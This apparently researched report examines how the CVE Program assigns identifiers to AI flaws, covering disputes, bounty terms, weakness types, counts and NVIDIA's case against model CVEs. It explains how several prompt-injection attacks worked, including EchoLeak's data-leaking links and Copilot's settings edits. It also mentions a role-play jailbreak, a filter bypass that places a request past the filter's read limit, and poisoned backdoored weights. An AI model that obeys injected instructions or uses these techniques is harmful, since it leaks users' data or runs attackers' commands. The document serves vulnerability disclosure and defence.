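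The CVE Program's Board minutes for 7 January 2026 weaken the limit further. According to them, the 72 hours for assigning an ID are meant to start only after someone has determined that there is a vulnerability, not when the report arrives. If a provider and a reporter disagree about whether a flaw is a vulnerability, there is no such determination and the 72 hours don't start. This is also hard to reconcile with the first-refusal rule, which lets a public flaw go to a Root after 72 hours without an answer. The minutes acknowledge that ambiguous wording causes misunderstandings about deadlines, but the list of changes made in August doesn't include that part of the rule.

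A CVE Program working group has been piloting a proposed "dibs" system for public flaws to which several CNAs want to assign an ID. According to the program, the system is meant to decide quickly which CNA assigns the ID and to prevent duplicates. It might help when an AI provider declines to assign an ID and more than one security firm wants to do so.

### What has happened in real disputes

Stenberg describes a dispute over the curl project's refusal to assign a CVE ID. Some versions of curl could accept a security certificate they should have rejected if a web address contained a host name that began with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would mostly need local access to the victim's machine or network. The project fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and decided not to assign an ID.

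The reporter appealed, and MITRE contacted curl on 10 February 2026. Stenberg sent the project's reasons and a link to the public discussion. MITRE asked for the reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and got much the same answer. On 24 June, MITRE's Top-Level Root agreed with curl that there was no vulnerability and called the decision final. MITRE didn't necessarily break the 72-hour limit, which applies only when a Root finds a vulnerability, but the reporter waited at least 134 days to learn that there would be no ID.

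Stenberg gives two different reasons for the refusal. In the summary that MITRE quoted, the bug wasn't a security vulnerability because a privileged local attacker would have to set up the conditions for it. Elsewhere, Stenberg calls it "lower than LOW", a risk so small that the project believed not issuing an ID would serve people better. Under the rules in force since August, the second reason might count as accepting that the bug is a vulnerability but declining to assign it an ID. For a private flaw, there would then be no need for a dispute.

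Other disputes have ended in the reporter's favor. In one, described in the January minutes, a second CNA published a record after an unnamed supplier had seen no vulnerability. The second CNA had gone to MITRE on behalf of a researcher, and MITRE had put the two CNAs in contact. Board members complained that settling such cases through long email threads was inefficient and made each case's history hard to follow. Several wanted a shared system for tracking disputes.

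In a discussion Stenberg started, an OpenVPN developer recalled that MITRE had issued IDs for reports the project had rejected. One report concerned a user who had put a management interface, which is off by default, on the public internet without a password. The developer thought this was hardly worth an ID. OpenVPN is now a CNA, and Stenberg recommended that other large open-source projects become CNAs to keep control over their own IDs. It isn't clear that OpenVPN was a CNA when MITRE overruled it, so the case may only show what happens to projects that aren't CNAs.

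There doesn't appear to be a documented case of a named AI provider refusing to assign an ID and another CNA then assigning one. The January case could be an example, but the minutes don't describe the supplier's products, so it is hard to predict how willing a Root would be to overrule OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Terms that restrict disclosure

A CNA can also lose its right of first refusal if it offers no way to request an ID without restrictive terms. The Board added this rule, 3.2.4.2, in August 2026. If the requester is a CNA with a suitable scope, it may then assign the ID itself.

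For example, a provider might accept reports only through a bounty platform whose terms forbid participants from discussing a flaw without permission. Because a CVE record needs a public reference, the provider could then block the record by withholding permission. Under the rule, the reporter wouldn't have to accept those terms before asking for an ID elsewhere.

In its bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw's existence or details to third parties or the public until it confirms in writing that they may. Read literally, this would stop a researcher from describing the flaw to MITRE. But Anthropic also says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Its older disclosure policy has nearly the same wording. OpenAI asks reporters not to share details while it works on a fix, and promises to agree on a disclosure timeline with them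 afterwards.

These documents don't show that either company has lost its first claim. The rule requires only one unrestricted method, which could be the public contact in the List of Partners. The Board probably didn't have ordinary embargoes in mind as restrictions, since the same rules list embargoes among the common elements of disclosure policies. An embargo with no end would be easier to challenge. The rule doesn't specify who decides whether a CNA's terms are too restrictive, so a reporter who relies on it should explain the problem to the Root or to the next CNA.

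The rule affects only the provider's standing in the CVE Program and doesn't release anyone from terms they have already accepted. For example, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, so a researcher who ignores the disclosure terms may lose that protection. It is safer to look for an unrestricted way to request an ID before submitting anything through a bounty platform.

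### The "Building Trust" scheme

*Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at Red Hat, proposed a procedure for reporting security flaws in AI models that anyone can download. Under this proposal, the reporter first contacts the model's provider through a confidential channel, and the provider investigates under a public policy. If the provider is a CNA and accepts that there is a security issue, it alone assigns the ID. If it isn't a CNA, a CVE Program partner assigns the ID. If the provider doesn't recognise a security issue or refuses an ID, the reporter can make a formal request to the CVE Program.

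Under the scheme, providers would also publish VEX statements, which show users whether a known flaw affects a particular product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would handle harmful or biased model behaviour separately and call it a "hazard", to avoid confusion with security flaws. But they count some model outputs as security flaws, including dangerous information that isn't generally available. They therefore draw the line between security and safety differently from OpenAI, which doesn't assign CVEs to jailbreaks.

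The procedure is simple and still roughly right as a first guide, but the present CVE rules differ from it in several ways:

| Question | *Building Trust* | CVE rules since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can assign if a provider that is a CNA accepts the flaw? | Only the provider | The provider has first refusal, but others may assign if it declines |
| What if the provider won't assign? | A formal request to the CVE Program, whatever the reason | The next step depends on the reason and on whether the flaw is public |
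| Who decides a disagreement? | The CVE Program, with no detailed procedure | The CNA, then the bodies above it |
| What if the provider doesn't answer? | No separate step | After 72 hours, a public flaw goes to a Root |
| Can the provider's terms cost it the first decision? | Not addressed | Yes, if it offers no unrestricted way to request an ID |

A reporter who follows the 2024 scheme today could lose time by opening a dispute over a flaw the provider has already accepted. If the flaw is public, the reporter might also not realise that a Root has to make a decision even if the provider never replies.

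## AI flaws that have received CVE identifiers

CNAs regularly assign CVE IDs to flaws in the software that loads AI models and in applications built on those models. Many of the application flaws involve prompt injection. IDs for flaws in what a model has learned are much rarer. The closest examples are two IDs from the 2019 series, one for a spam filter and one for Apple's Face ID.

### Software that loads or serves models

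A program loads a saved model by turning the file of weights back into objects in memory, a step called deserialization. Commands hidden in the file can run during this step. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has a setting that is supposed to load the weights and refuse everything else.

CVE-2025-32434 identifies a flaw that lets attackers bypass that setting. According to *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), it affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Developers who had taken the recommended precaution could still lose control of their computers by opening a malicious model file. GitHub assigned the ID and classified the flaw as CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data). PyTorch 2.6.0 fixes it.

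This case is easy to judge under the CVE rules because the setting was in effect an explicit security policy, attackers could violate it, and a new version enforced it again.

Some flaws in model servers could also occur in ordinary web software, such as a video site. *Last Week in AI Security* reports one such flaw in the model server vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, which let an attacker run code on the server by submitting a malicious video link.

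### Prompt injection in applications and agents

LangChain is a toolkit for building applications on language models. One of its components answered arithmetic questions by having a model write a Python program, which LangChain ran. Someone could word a question so that the model wrote a different program, and LangChain would run that too. MITRE gave this flaw the ID CVE-2023-29374 in April 2023 and described it as allowing prompt injection attacks.

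In the CVE record for the LangChain flaw, MITRE entered "n/a" for the supplier, product, version and flaw type, so LangChain's name appears only in the description and links. A scanner that relied on the product field would have missed the flaw. CISA added the flaw type and a severity score of 9.8 in February 2025, nearly two years later.

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's private data. The research group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft published the record that June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker's instructions reach the assistant, which looks up private data and puts it in a web link that leads to the attacker's server.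 Willison blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

Microsoft's CVE record for EchoLeak describes the flaw in a single sentence about "AI command injection" and doesn't explain what the company changed. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity, which the NVD didn't count.

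The description of CVE-2025-53773 is even less informative. The flaw affected GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* explains that Copilot could change project files, including a settings file, without the user's approval. By planting instructions in source code, an attacker could use this to run commands on the developer's computer. Microsoft described the flaw as command injection and mentioned neither a model nor a prompt. The words "prompt injection" appear in the record only in the web address of a researcher's blog post.

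Amazon, which is also a CNA, assigned an ID to a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted tool for programming with AI agents. According to the record from late 2026, as reproduced by CIRCL, the flaw could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's development environment when an agent repeated crafted content back to the user. Amazon said the flaw affected only agents running "specific models", such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The company fixed it on its own servers and told customers they had nothing to do. OpenAI's policy would generally rule out an ID in such a case.

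The table covers these four flaws and one in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, where prompt injection could reveal a private entry in a project's issue tracker. Its sources are the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) and *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), GCVE (2025) for EchoLeak, GCVE's *CWE-1427* for GitLab, and CIRCL for Kiro Web. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) identifies the linked code change that fixed LangChain.

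| Flaw | CNA | Affected product | Type of flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, CVE-2023-29374 | MITRE | "n/a", but the description gives LangChain up to 0.0.131 | "n/a", then CWE-74 from CISA | A change to LangChain's code |
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | GitLab EE, from version 16.0 | CWE-1427 | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, with no version number | CWE-74 | On Microsoft's servers, with no details |
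| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft | Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 | CWE-77 | Version 17.14.12 |
| Kiro Web, late 2026 | Amazon | Kiro Web before 30 October 2026 | CWE-78 and CWE-1427 | On Amazon's servers, with no details |

### The model's obedience or the missing barrier

In each of these attacks, a model follows instructions that it should have ignored. The CNAs nevertheless placed the flaw in the application, which trusted the model's output or gave the model too much freedom to act. None of the records lists a model as the affected product.

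LangChain's calculator shows why this makes sense. It ran any Python the model wrote, so it could have run harmful code written by mistake even if the model had refused every malicious request. If LangChain had accepted only arithmetic, an attacker who tricked the model could have caused nothing worse than a wrong answer. That restriction works however the model behaves, and a developer can check it by reading the code.

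The fixes for LangChain, GitLab and GitHub Copilot support this reading. LangChain's maintainers changed their own code and didn't need to retrain a model. GitLab and Microsoft released new versions of software that customers install, with Microsoft updating the code editor. A similar flaw in Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors, also fits. According to GCVE, opening an untrusted project in Theia could replace the AI's system instructions with an attacker's, and version 1.71.0 fixed the flaw.

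EchoLeak is less conclusive because its CVE record is compatible with three fixes. Microsoft could have stopped the leak without changing the model by blocking the outgoing link, but it could also have added a filter or trained the model to resist such instructions.

Kiro Web is the hardest case to classify as either a model flaw or an application flaw. The attack depended on which model the agent was running, so some models presumably didn't repeat the crafted content in a harmful form. Amazon could have removed the danger by withdrawing the listed models. But it named only Kiro Web as the product and classed the flaw partly as operating-system command injection, a failure to keep outside text from becoming a command. The record lists DeepSeek's model as a condition for the attack, much as another record might note that a bug occurs only on Windows.

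These records are good evidence of which AI flaws CNAs accept, but much weaker evidence of where AI systems go wrong. Suppliers repair what they control, and LangChain's maintainers couldn't retrain another company's model even if its susceptibility to manipulation was the deeper cause of a flaw. The CVE list also omits flaws that CNAs decline to number. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, for example, so the list would contain few of them even if they were common. NVIDIA goes further and argues that CVE IDs should generally cover applications and frameworks, not models.

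### The spam filter and Face ID

CVE-2019-20634, which MITRE published in March 2020, covers a flaw in Proofpoint's Email Protection. The product used a machine learning model to help score how likely each message was to be spam, and it wrote these scores into the message headers. Researchers collected enough scores to train an imitation of the model, which they could study to learn what kinds of email scored well.

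The CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634* has "n/a" in the product field. MITRE's description names Email Protection up to 8 September 2019, but not the model. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies the scoring engine as MLX, but lists the affected product as all versions of Email Protection.

Proofpoint thought the danger was small. It pointed out that the copied score was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that MLX played no part in detecting viruses. Most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so an attacker's copy would soon be out of date.

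It is unclear whether the flaw was that the model could be fooled or that the product leaked the model's scores. Proofpoint's advice deals only with the leak. It recommended rejecting mail to addresses that don't exist, so that automatic replies wouldn't carry scores back to the sender, and offered the option of removing the scores from headers. The severity score of 3.7 also reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, which fits leaked scores better than misjudged email.

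It might be harder to get a CVE identifier for the same report under the current rule on bypassing imperfect detection. A reporter would have a better chance by focusing on the leaked scores, which the supplier could simply stop sending.

**Apple's Face ID** unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face. CVE-2019-8760 covers Face ID's failure to reject a physical 3D likeness of the owner. Apple assigned the ID and, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2019-8760 (GCVE-0-2019-8760)* (2019), listed the affected product as iOS before version 13. In Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019), the entry applies to the iPhone X and later.

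Apple "addressed" this flaw "by improving Face ID machine learning models" and did not mention adding a check around them. This is the clearest example of a CNA treating a model's learned behaviour as part of a vulnerability, and it seems to have caused no controversy.

Three features of Face ID made the decision easier. The model controls access to the phone, so a wrong answer can let a stranger in. The security policy is also obvious, since a likeness of the owner shouldn't unlock the phone. And Apple distributes the models with iOS, so it could give users a version number to look for. A chatbot that writes something its provider trained it to refuse may have none of these features.

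Apple's wording doesn't show how complete the fix was. A better recogniser may reject the likeness that researchers built but still accept a more carefully made one. If someone had unlocked iOS 13 with an improved likeness, Apple would have had to decide whether that was the old flaw or a new one.

### Weakness types for AI flaws

CWE, the list of types of mistake, has only a few entries specific to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from April 2026, gathers 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses. Four of them exist only because of AI:

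| Type | Mistake | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | The product doesn't cope with inputs built to mislead an automated recogniser | A door camera opens for a printed mask |
| CWE-1426 | The product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | A support site displays a model's reply without removing a harmful script |
| CWE-1427 | The product builds prompts in a way that mixes outside text with the developer's instructions | A coding assistant obeys a command hidden in a file's name |
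| CWE-1434 | The product runs a model with settings that cause too many errors | A tool that copies out drug doses uses a setting meant for creative writing |

The other 13 are familiar software mistakes, such as missing permission checks, command injection and the unsafe deserialization in PyTorch. MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes like these.

CWE-1427 is the entry for prompt injection. A contributor from the security firm Praetorian proposed it in June 2024, and MITRE added it to the CWE list that November, so LangChain's original record could not cite it. The entry mostly describes the weakness as a fault in how an application assembles prompts. In its first example, an application asks a chatbot to compare two items named by the user, and the attacker adds an unrelated command to one of the names. The suggested fix is to check that each name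 has the right format before it reaches the model.

The entry partly covers the model itself, since it lists training that doesn't account for malicious inputs as one possible cause of the weakness and better training as one remedy. MITRE also warns that jailbreaks and prompts built from untrustworthy third-party sources, as in indirect prompt injection, may have different root causes. The type that many people would choose for any prompt injection may therefore be wrong for the hidden-instruction attacks behind EchoLeak, and a CNA that wanted to assign a CVE identifier to a jailbreak would find no weakness entry written for it.

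MITRE acknowledges in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* that it is still hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. For example, "prompt injection" names something an attacker does, whereas CWE is supposed to describe what the developer got wrong. It matters little to MITRE whether insecure behaviour comes from code, configuration or training data, so CWE could in principle include more learned behaviour. MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026, with changes to how it represents weaknesses and their relationships (*News & Events*, 2026).

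CNAs have used the existing entries inconsistently:

- For LangChain, CISA chose CWE-74, a broad type for injection into another component. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-29374 langchain* (2023), which copies GitHub's advisory data, also has CWE-94, code injection.
- Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under CWE-77, command injection. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows a move to CWE-74 on 20 February 2026. CWE-74 is the more general of the two, and CWE-1427 had been available for over a year.
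- GitHub Copilot's flaw is under CWE-77. That isn't wrong, because CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, but it hides the connection with AI.
- The NVD gave Proofpoint's flaw the type "incorrect comparison", according to NIST, which describes neither a leaked score nor a model that someone can imitate.
- The NVD filed the Face ID flaw under CWE-287, improper authentication. CWE-1039 would also fit, since the likeness was an input made to mislead a recogniser.

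Searching by weakness type therefore gives a poor picture of prompt injection. In early November 2026, vuln.today's *CWE-1427* listed 17 CVE IDs, none of them on CISA's list of exploited flaws. Such a search would miss the LangChain, EchoLeak and GitHub Copilot flaws because their records use other types. One listed ID is for a flaw that lets an attacker make a Johnson Controls installer load the wrong file, with no apparent connection to language models. Somebody probably mistyped CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths.

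An earlier listing in another database, *CWE-1427*, had seven IDs, at least four of them for Salesforce products. With so few IDs, one supplier's filing practices can be mistaken for a broader trend.

Automation may not solve this soon. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on whether language models can choose the right CWE type for vulnerable code. The models often identified the right family of types but chose the wrong type within it. Okeke graded their answers against existing NVD data and acknowledged that the data might also contain errors.

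### How many AI flaws have IDs

Since neither product names nor weakness types reliably identify AI flaws, anyone who wants to count them has to classify the descriptions. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, did this for about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and presented the results at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. The classifier was a group of AI agents arranged in an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another reviews it. The agents sorted each record into one of three categories:

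| Category | Meaning | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | No relevant connection with AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain | A traditional flaw in software that AI systems depend on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | A flaw open to attacks aimed at the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages. By this count, about two-thirds of AI-related records describe traditional flaws such as PyTorch's. The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from NIST. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's attack types still had few records. Those attacks may be rare in real products, researchers may seldom look for them, or CNAs may reject the reports.

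The figure for adversarial flaws is less certain. Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate, and even a low one could distort a category this small. If the agents had wrongly labelled just one in 200 of the non-AI records as adversarial, they would have added about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole category contains. The agents probably also missed some adversarial flaws, because some descriptions don't mention AI. Microsoft's text for GitHub Copilot, for example, mentions only a command injection, so a classifier would have to recognise the product's name. Maugeri recommends adding full advisories and other outside sources, and using more advanced language models.

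In a newer count, the security company Expel tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVE IDs from 50 AI vendors (*The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*). That is fewer than Maugeri's total of roughly 2,000, even though the CVE list has grown rapidly. The two counts use different methods, so comparing them can't show whether AI flaws are becoming more common. A count by vendor depends on which companies qualify as AI vendors. It could include an ordinary login bug at an AI company and miss a prompt injection flaw in a bank's app.

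Expel also puts "actual AI exploitation evidence" at 4.2%. This figure combines signs of exploitation risk with evidence of real attacks, so it probably overstates the share of flaws that attackers have used. It is much higher than the share of all CVE IDs on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, but CISA requires stronger evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that attackers favour AI products.

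Many security problems in AI projects never receive a CVE ID. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained text classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or at most about 310, had a CVE ID. The problems fell into four groups: the system and its software, external tools, models, and data.

This doesn't mean that CNAs missed 99.9% of the vulnerabilities, because several discussions may concern the same bug, and others may be questions, false alarms or feature requests. But a developer who checks only the CVE list before adopting an AI library will miss most of what its users have said about its security.

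## Whether a flaw in a model's learned behaviour is a vulnerability

CVE IDs for learned behaviour are rare, and NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping them rare. Its conclusion seems right for most of the flaws people report in models. But its premises are too weak to support a general rule, and they apply poorly to a model that leaks private training data.

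### NVIDIA's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A model under attack is performing inference as designed. (Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output.) The model itself has therefore violated no guarantee.
3. Any model that people can query without restriction is open to the same families of attack, so an ID for one model would tell its users nothing they could act on.
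4. The remedies, such as access control, query monitoring and output filtering, belong in the application.

Any ID should therefore name the application. NVIDIA suggests asking two questions before giving an ID to a model: whether the model broke a security guarantee by not carrying out inference as intended, and whether the issue is specific enough to that model that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

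It compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection. Applications use SQL to query databases. A shop's website might build a query from whatever a visitor types into the search box. If the site doesn't check that text, an attacker can insert a yes-or-no question, such as whether the administrator's password begins with a letter before M, and infer the answer from how the page loads. With enough questions, the attacker can work out the whole password. The database runs every query correctly, so the flaw is in the application that let a stranger write queries.

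NVIDIA makes an exception for models whose training data somebody deliberately poisoned to implant a backdoor. The resulting weights are a particular file that people can identify and track, so a CVE ID may be worthwhile. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where the data came from and whether the file is authentic.

NVIDIA makes models as well as the software that runs them, so it would gain from an exemption for models. But it argues for assigning IDs to flaws in model servers, and it makes one of those too. *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's blog post for the security company Zafran, mentions recent CVE records for bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server.

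### Published claims as security policies

The first premise leaves out half of the CVE definition. A flaw can also qualify because it lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy, and the CVE Program lists violations of a "security policy or claim" among the matters for a CNA's judgment. A provider's public statements about a model can therefore affect whether a flaw qualifies, depending on what the provider promises.

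Suppose a provider promises in its documentation that text inside a document can't make its assistant send email. That promise is a security policy because it determines who may cause the assistant to act, and a hidden instruction that makes the assistant send an email violates it. If the provider had instead reported that its model resisted 97% of injection attempts in a test, customers would know to expect about three failures in every hundred similar attempts, and one successful attack wouldn't contradict the claim. A successful attack also wouldn't contradict a claim like "our most secure model yet", which is too vague to check.

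If a flaw counted as a vulnerability only when it broke a published promise, providers that promised less would get fewer CVE IDs. Recognising implicit policies partly solves this problem. For example, people who use an email assistant reasonably expect that strangers can't give it instructions, whether or not the provider has written that down.

Model weights arguably count as a product, since providers release models under names, customers choose between them, and NVIDIA itself calls them "software artifacts". A CNA can also avoid the question by naming whatever contains the model, as Apple did when it listed iOS as the product in its Face ID record.

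### Working as trained and working as intended

A security bug is a vulnerability because it allows something the designer didn't intend, even though the program carries out its instructions exactly as written. Similarly, a jailbroken model computes its output from its weights in the normal way, but that doesn't rule out a vulnerability.

NVIDIA seems to use both standards. Its test is based on the model's *intended* function, yet it dismisses adversarial inputs, arguing that the model applies its parameters "as trained". If a provider trains a model to refuse requests for poison recipes and the model writes one anyway, it is working as trained but not as intended. Face ID's models presumably also worked as trained when they processed the 3D likeness, and Apple still assigned a CVE ID.

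The premise is more plausible for open-ended text. Face ID either accepts or rejects a face, and everyone agrees that it should reject a stranger holding a replica of the owner's head. But if a novelist asks a chatbot how a character might poison someone, even the provider's own staff may disagree about the right reply, which makes it hard to show that the model has departed from its intended behaviour.

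The comparison with SQL has a different problem, which is that AI systems generally lack a safeguard that databases have. Databases offer a reliable way to mark a visitor's text as data so that it can never run as a command, and the shop's programmers failed to use it. Cisco points out that AI systems generally don't separate the control plane (commands) from the data plane (content). A developer can put a document between markers and tell the model to treat it as content only, but the model may still follow instructions in the document.

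Under rule 4.2.14, a function that cannot be used safely gets a single ID, rather than one for each application that uses it. So if developers have no safe way to give a model untrusted text, the SQL comparison supports assigning an ID to the model.

NVIDIA could reply that developers can use a model safely by limiting what its output can do. LangChain, for example, could have protected its calculator by accepting only arithmetic. This works less well for an assistant that reads email and acts on it, because limits strict enough to stop every attack would also stop much of its work. A CNA that isn't sure whether there is a safe way to use the model should give each vulnerable application its own ID, which is the result NVIDIA wants, though for a different reason.

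### Flaws that all models share

The CVE rules don't exclude a flaw for being widespread. Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may treat changes over time as new vulnerabilities. One of the CVE Program's examples is CVE-2004-2761, which covers MD5, an algorithm for making short fingerprints of data, rather than any one program that uses it. Once attackers could make two different files with the same fingerprint, they could forge documents that computers trusted.

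The MD5 record was useful because people could switch to a stronger algorithm. No language model appears to be immune to prompt injection, so an ID meaning "language models obey injected instructions" wouldn't lead anyone to a safer product. NVIDIA's third premise is convincing if the proposed ID is that broad.

This argument is less convincing for a specific flaw. SQL injection is also a family of attacks, but each vulnerable program can have its own ID, and people don't generally object that such an ID only records that databases accept queries. Flaws in models can be specific too. The Kiro Web flaw, for example, affected only agents running certain models. If an attack works on some models but not others, an ID could help users choose between them.

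### Retraining as a fix

NVIDIA's last premise, that remedies belong in the application, can't hold for weights that anyone can download, because an attacker can run them without the application or its filters. Differential privacy, one of NVIDIA's own examples, also fits the premise badly. NVIDIA lists it among the mitigations to apply "at the system level", but developers usually apply it during training, by adding enough noise to limit any single record's influence on the weights.

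Apple fixed a Face ID flaw by improving its models, so at least one CNA has treated a change to learned behaviour as a fix. A flaw can also get a CVE ID without a fix. The bigger difficulty is confirming that retraining has worked, because testers have to keep trying the attack, whereas a reviewer can read a code change and see that the dangerous path is gone.

Suppose an attack worked in 40 of 100 attempts before retraining and in none of 100 afterwards. If the attempts are independent, the testers can only be 95% confident that the success rate is now below about 3%. A model with a true rate of 0.3% would show no successes in 100 attempts roughly three times in four. An attacker who made 1,000 automated attempts against that model would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

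Conventional patches can be incomplete too, and under rule 4.2.8, CNAs can decide whether what remains is a new vulnerability. Retraining can therefore count as a fix, but a CNA should be cautious about calling it a complete one.

### Six cases under the rules

These verdicts are based on the rules of August 2026. CNAs don't have to agree with them, and a small change in the facts could reverse several.

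| Case | Is it a vulnerability? | Product to name |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak produces forbidden text | Usually not | None, unless a filter has a specific flaw |
| A model obeys injected instructions | Yes, if the attacker gains access or causes an action | Usually the application |
| An altered image fools a classifier | Yes, if the classifier protects something | The product that relies on the classifier |
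| A model reveals private training data | Yes | The model, or the service that hosts it |
| A model states a falsehood and there is no attacker | No | None |
| Someone has put a backdoor in a weights file | Usually, though the CNA has a choice | The particular weights |

#### A jailbreak

A user who gets a poison recipe by asking the model to write it as dialogue in a play hasn't read anyone else's messages, changed anyone else's data or crashed anything. The provider's ban on poison recipes is a policy, but it governs what the model may write rather than who may access which data or functions, so it is doubtful that it counts as a *security* policy.

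Sidhpurwala and colleagues would be more willing to count such a flaw as a vulnerability. They see a loss of confidentiality when a model reveals what its documentation says it shouldn't, including dangerous information that isn't generally available. By their standard, instructions that nobody could find elsewhere might qualify, but a recipe from any chemistry textbook wouldn't.

Rule 4.1.6, which covers bypassing inherently imperfect detection, mostly counts against assigning a CVE ID to a jailbreak. Nobody expects a filter or refusal training to catch every harmful request, so a jailbreak resembles a message that gets past a spam filter.

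There are three ways to argue the opposite:

- **Refusal isn't detection.** A separate filter that scans prompts is clearly a detection technique. Refusal training shapes how the model responds, so a reporter could argue that the rule doesn't apply to it. But the model still has to recognise a harmful request before refusing it, and the argument only removes an obstacle. The reporter would still have to show a security impact.
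- **The technique is "fundamentally ineffective".** This exception could apply if a single phrase switched off every refusal on every subject. Some critics might go further and argue that refusal training is ineffective because people keep finding jailbreaks. On that reading almost any imperfect defence would fall under the exception, and the rule would have no purpose.
- **The implementation has a specific vulnerability.** For example, a filter might read only the first 4,000 characters of a prompt, so that an attacker could put the harmful request after them. This deserves an ID for the same reason as Picklescan's missing entry for pip, but it is a flaw in ordinary code.

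An ordinary jailbreak therefore shouldn't get a CVE ID, and OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks is defensible on this point. The answer could change if refusals were used to control access. For example, a provider might train a model to refuse certain requests from everyone except vetted biologists. An outsider who got past those refusals would gain access reserved for the biologists, which looks much more like a conventional security breach.

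#### Injected instructions

If an attacker sends a message that makes an email assistant forward a victim's invoices, the invoices are no longer confidential. One of the products involved has a vulnerability, and all that remains is to determine which one.

According to Keller, the CVE Program's AI working group reached an early conclusion that an injection generally shouldn't have an ID if it merely gets past detection, but can have one if it produces a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data. This distinction fits the rules well. An attacker gains almost nothing by using hidden text to make a summariser write in rhyme, but hidden text that makes it send out the contents of a private folder has the same effect as a conventional leak.

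Keller also reports that seven issues in ChatGPT, which attackers might have used to leak personal data, had no CVE IDs. Keller explains that such issues concern a system's behaviour rather than a discrete, patchable defect. That can't be the whole explanation, because EchoLeak was also a leak through prompt injection and Microsoft gave it an ID. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE IDs to flaws on its own servers.

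The CVE ID should normally name the application, because it let untrusted text lead to a harmful action. A CNA could reasonably name the model if its provider had promised that it would ignore instructions in such text, or if developers had no safe way to use it for its advertised purpose. The CWE entry for prompt injection, as CIRCL reproduces it, is somewhat compatible with naming the model, since the weakness can also arise when a developer bundles the model with the software.

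#### An adversarial image

CWE-1039 already covers poor handling of deceptive inputs as a type of weakness. Whether a particular flaw is a vulnerability depends on what the product does with the classifier's output. An attacker gains nothing by altering a few pixels so that a photo album labels a dog as a cat, but can get through a locked door if a printed mask fools the classifier that controls it.

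Using a mask or a model of a head is a physical attack, which CNAs should normally disregard. Rule 4.1.4 makes an exception if a specific security feature, supported claim or policy defends the product against the attack. The exception applies here because face recognition on a lock is a security feature meant to keep out everyone but the owner.

The car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is a harder case. The attacker who put the stickers on the sign corrupted the information the car acts on, which is arguably a loss of integrity, and someone could die. But the sign isn't part of the car, and a human driver could also miss a defaced sign. A CVE ID is easier to justify if the manufacturer claims that the car copes with altered signs. Without that claim, a CNA could plausibly treat the flaw as a safety defect and leave it to car regulators.

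In all these examples, NVIDIA would place the flaw in the application, because the application didn't detect or limit the adversarial input. That is often the most useful place to put it, since customers buy a finished product, such as a lock or a car, with the classifier inside it.

#### Private training data

If a hospital trains a model on patients' letters and publishes the weights, a stranger could type the opening words of a typical letter and have the model complete it with a real patient's name and diagnosis. NVIDIA holds that the model is behaving as expected in this case, although the patient would not expect the disclosure and the hospital presumably wouldn't either.

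The SQL comparison is weakest here. The shop's database is meant to store passwords, and the application is meant to keep strangers from reading them. Nobody meant the hospital's model to store patients' letters, so there was no reason to restrict access to it. The confidential information is in the weights file, which is already public, so no application could protect it either.

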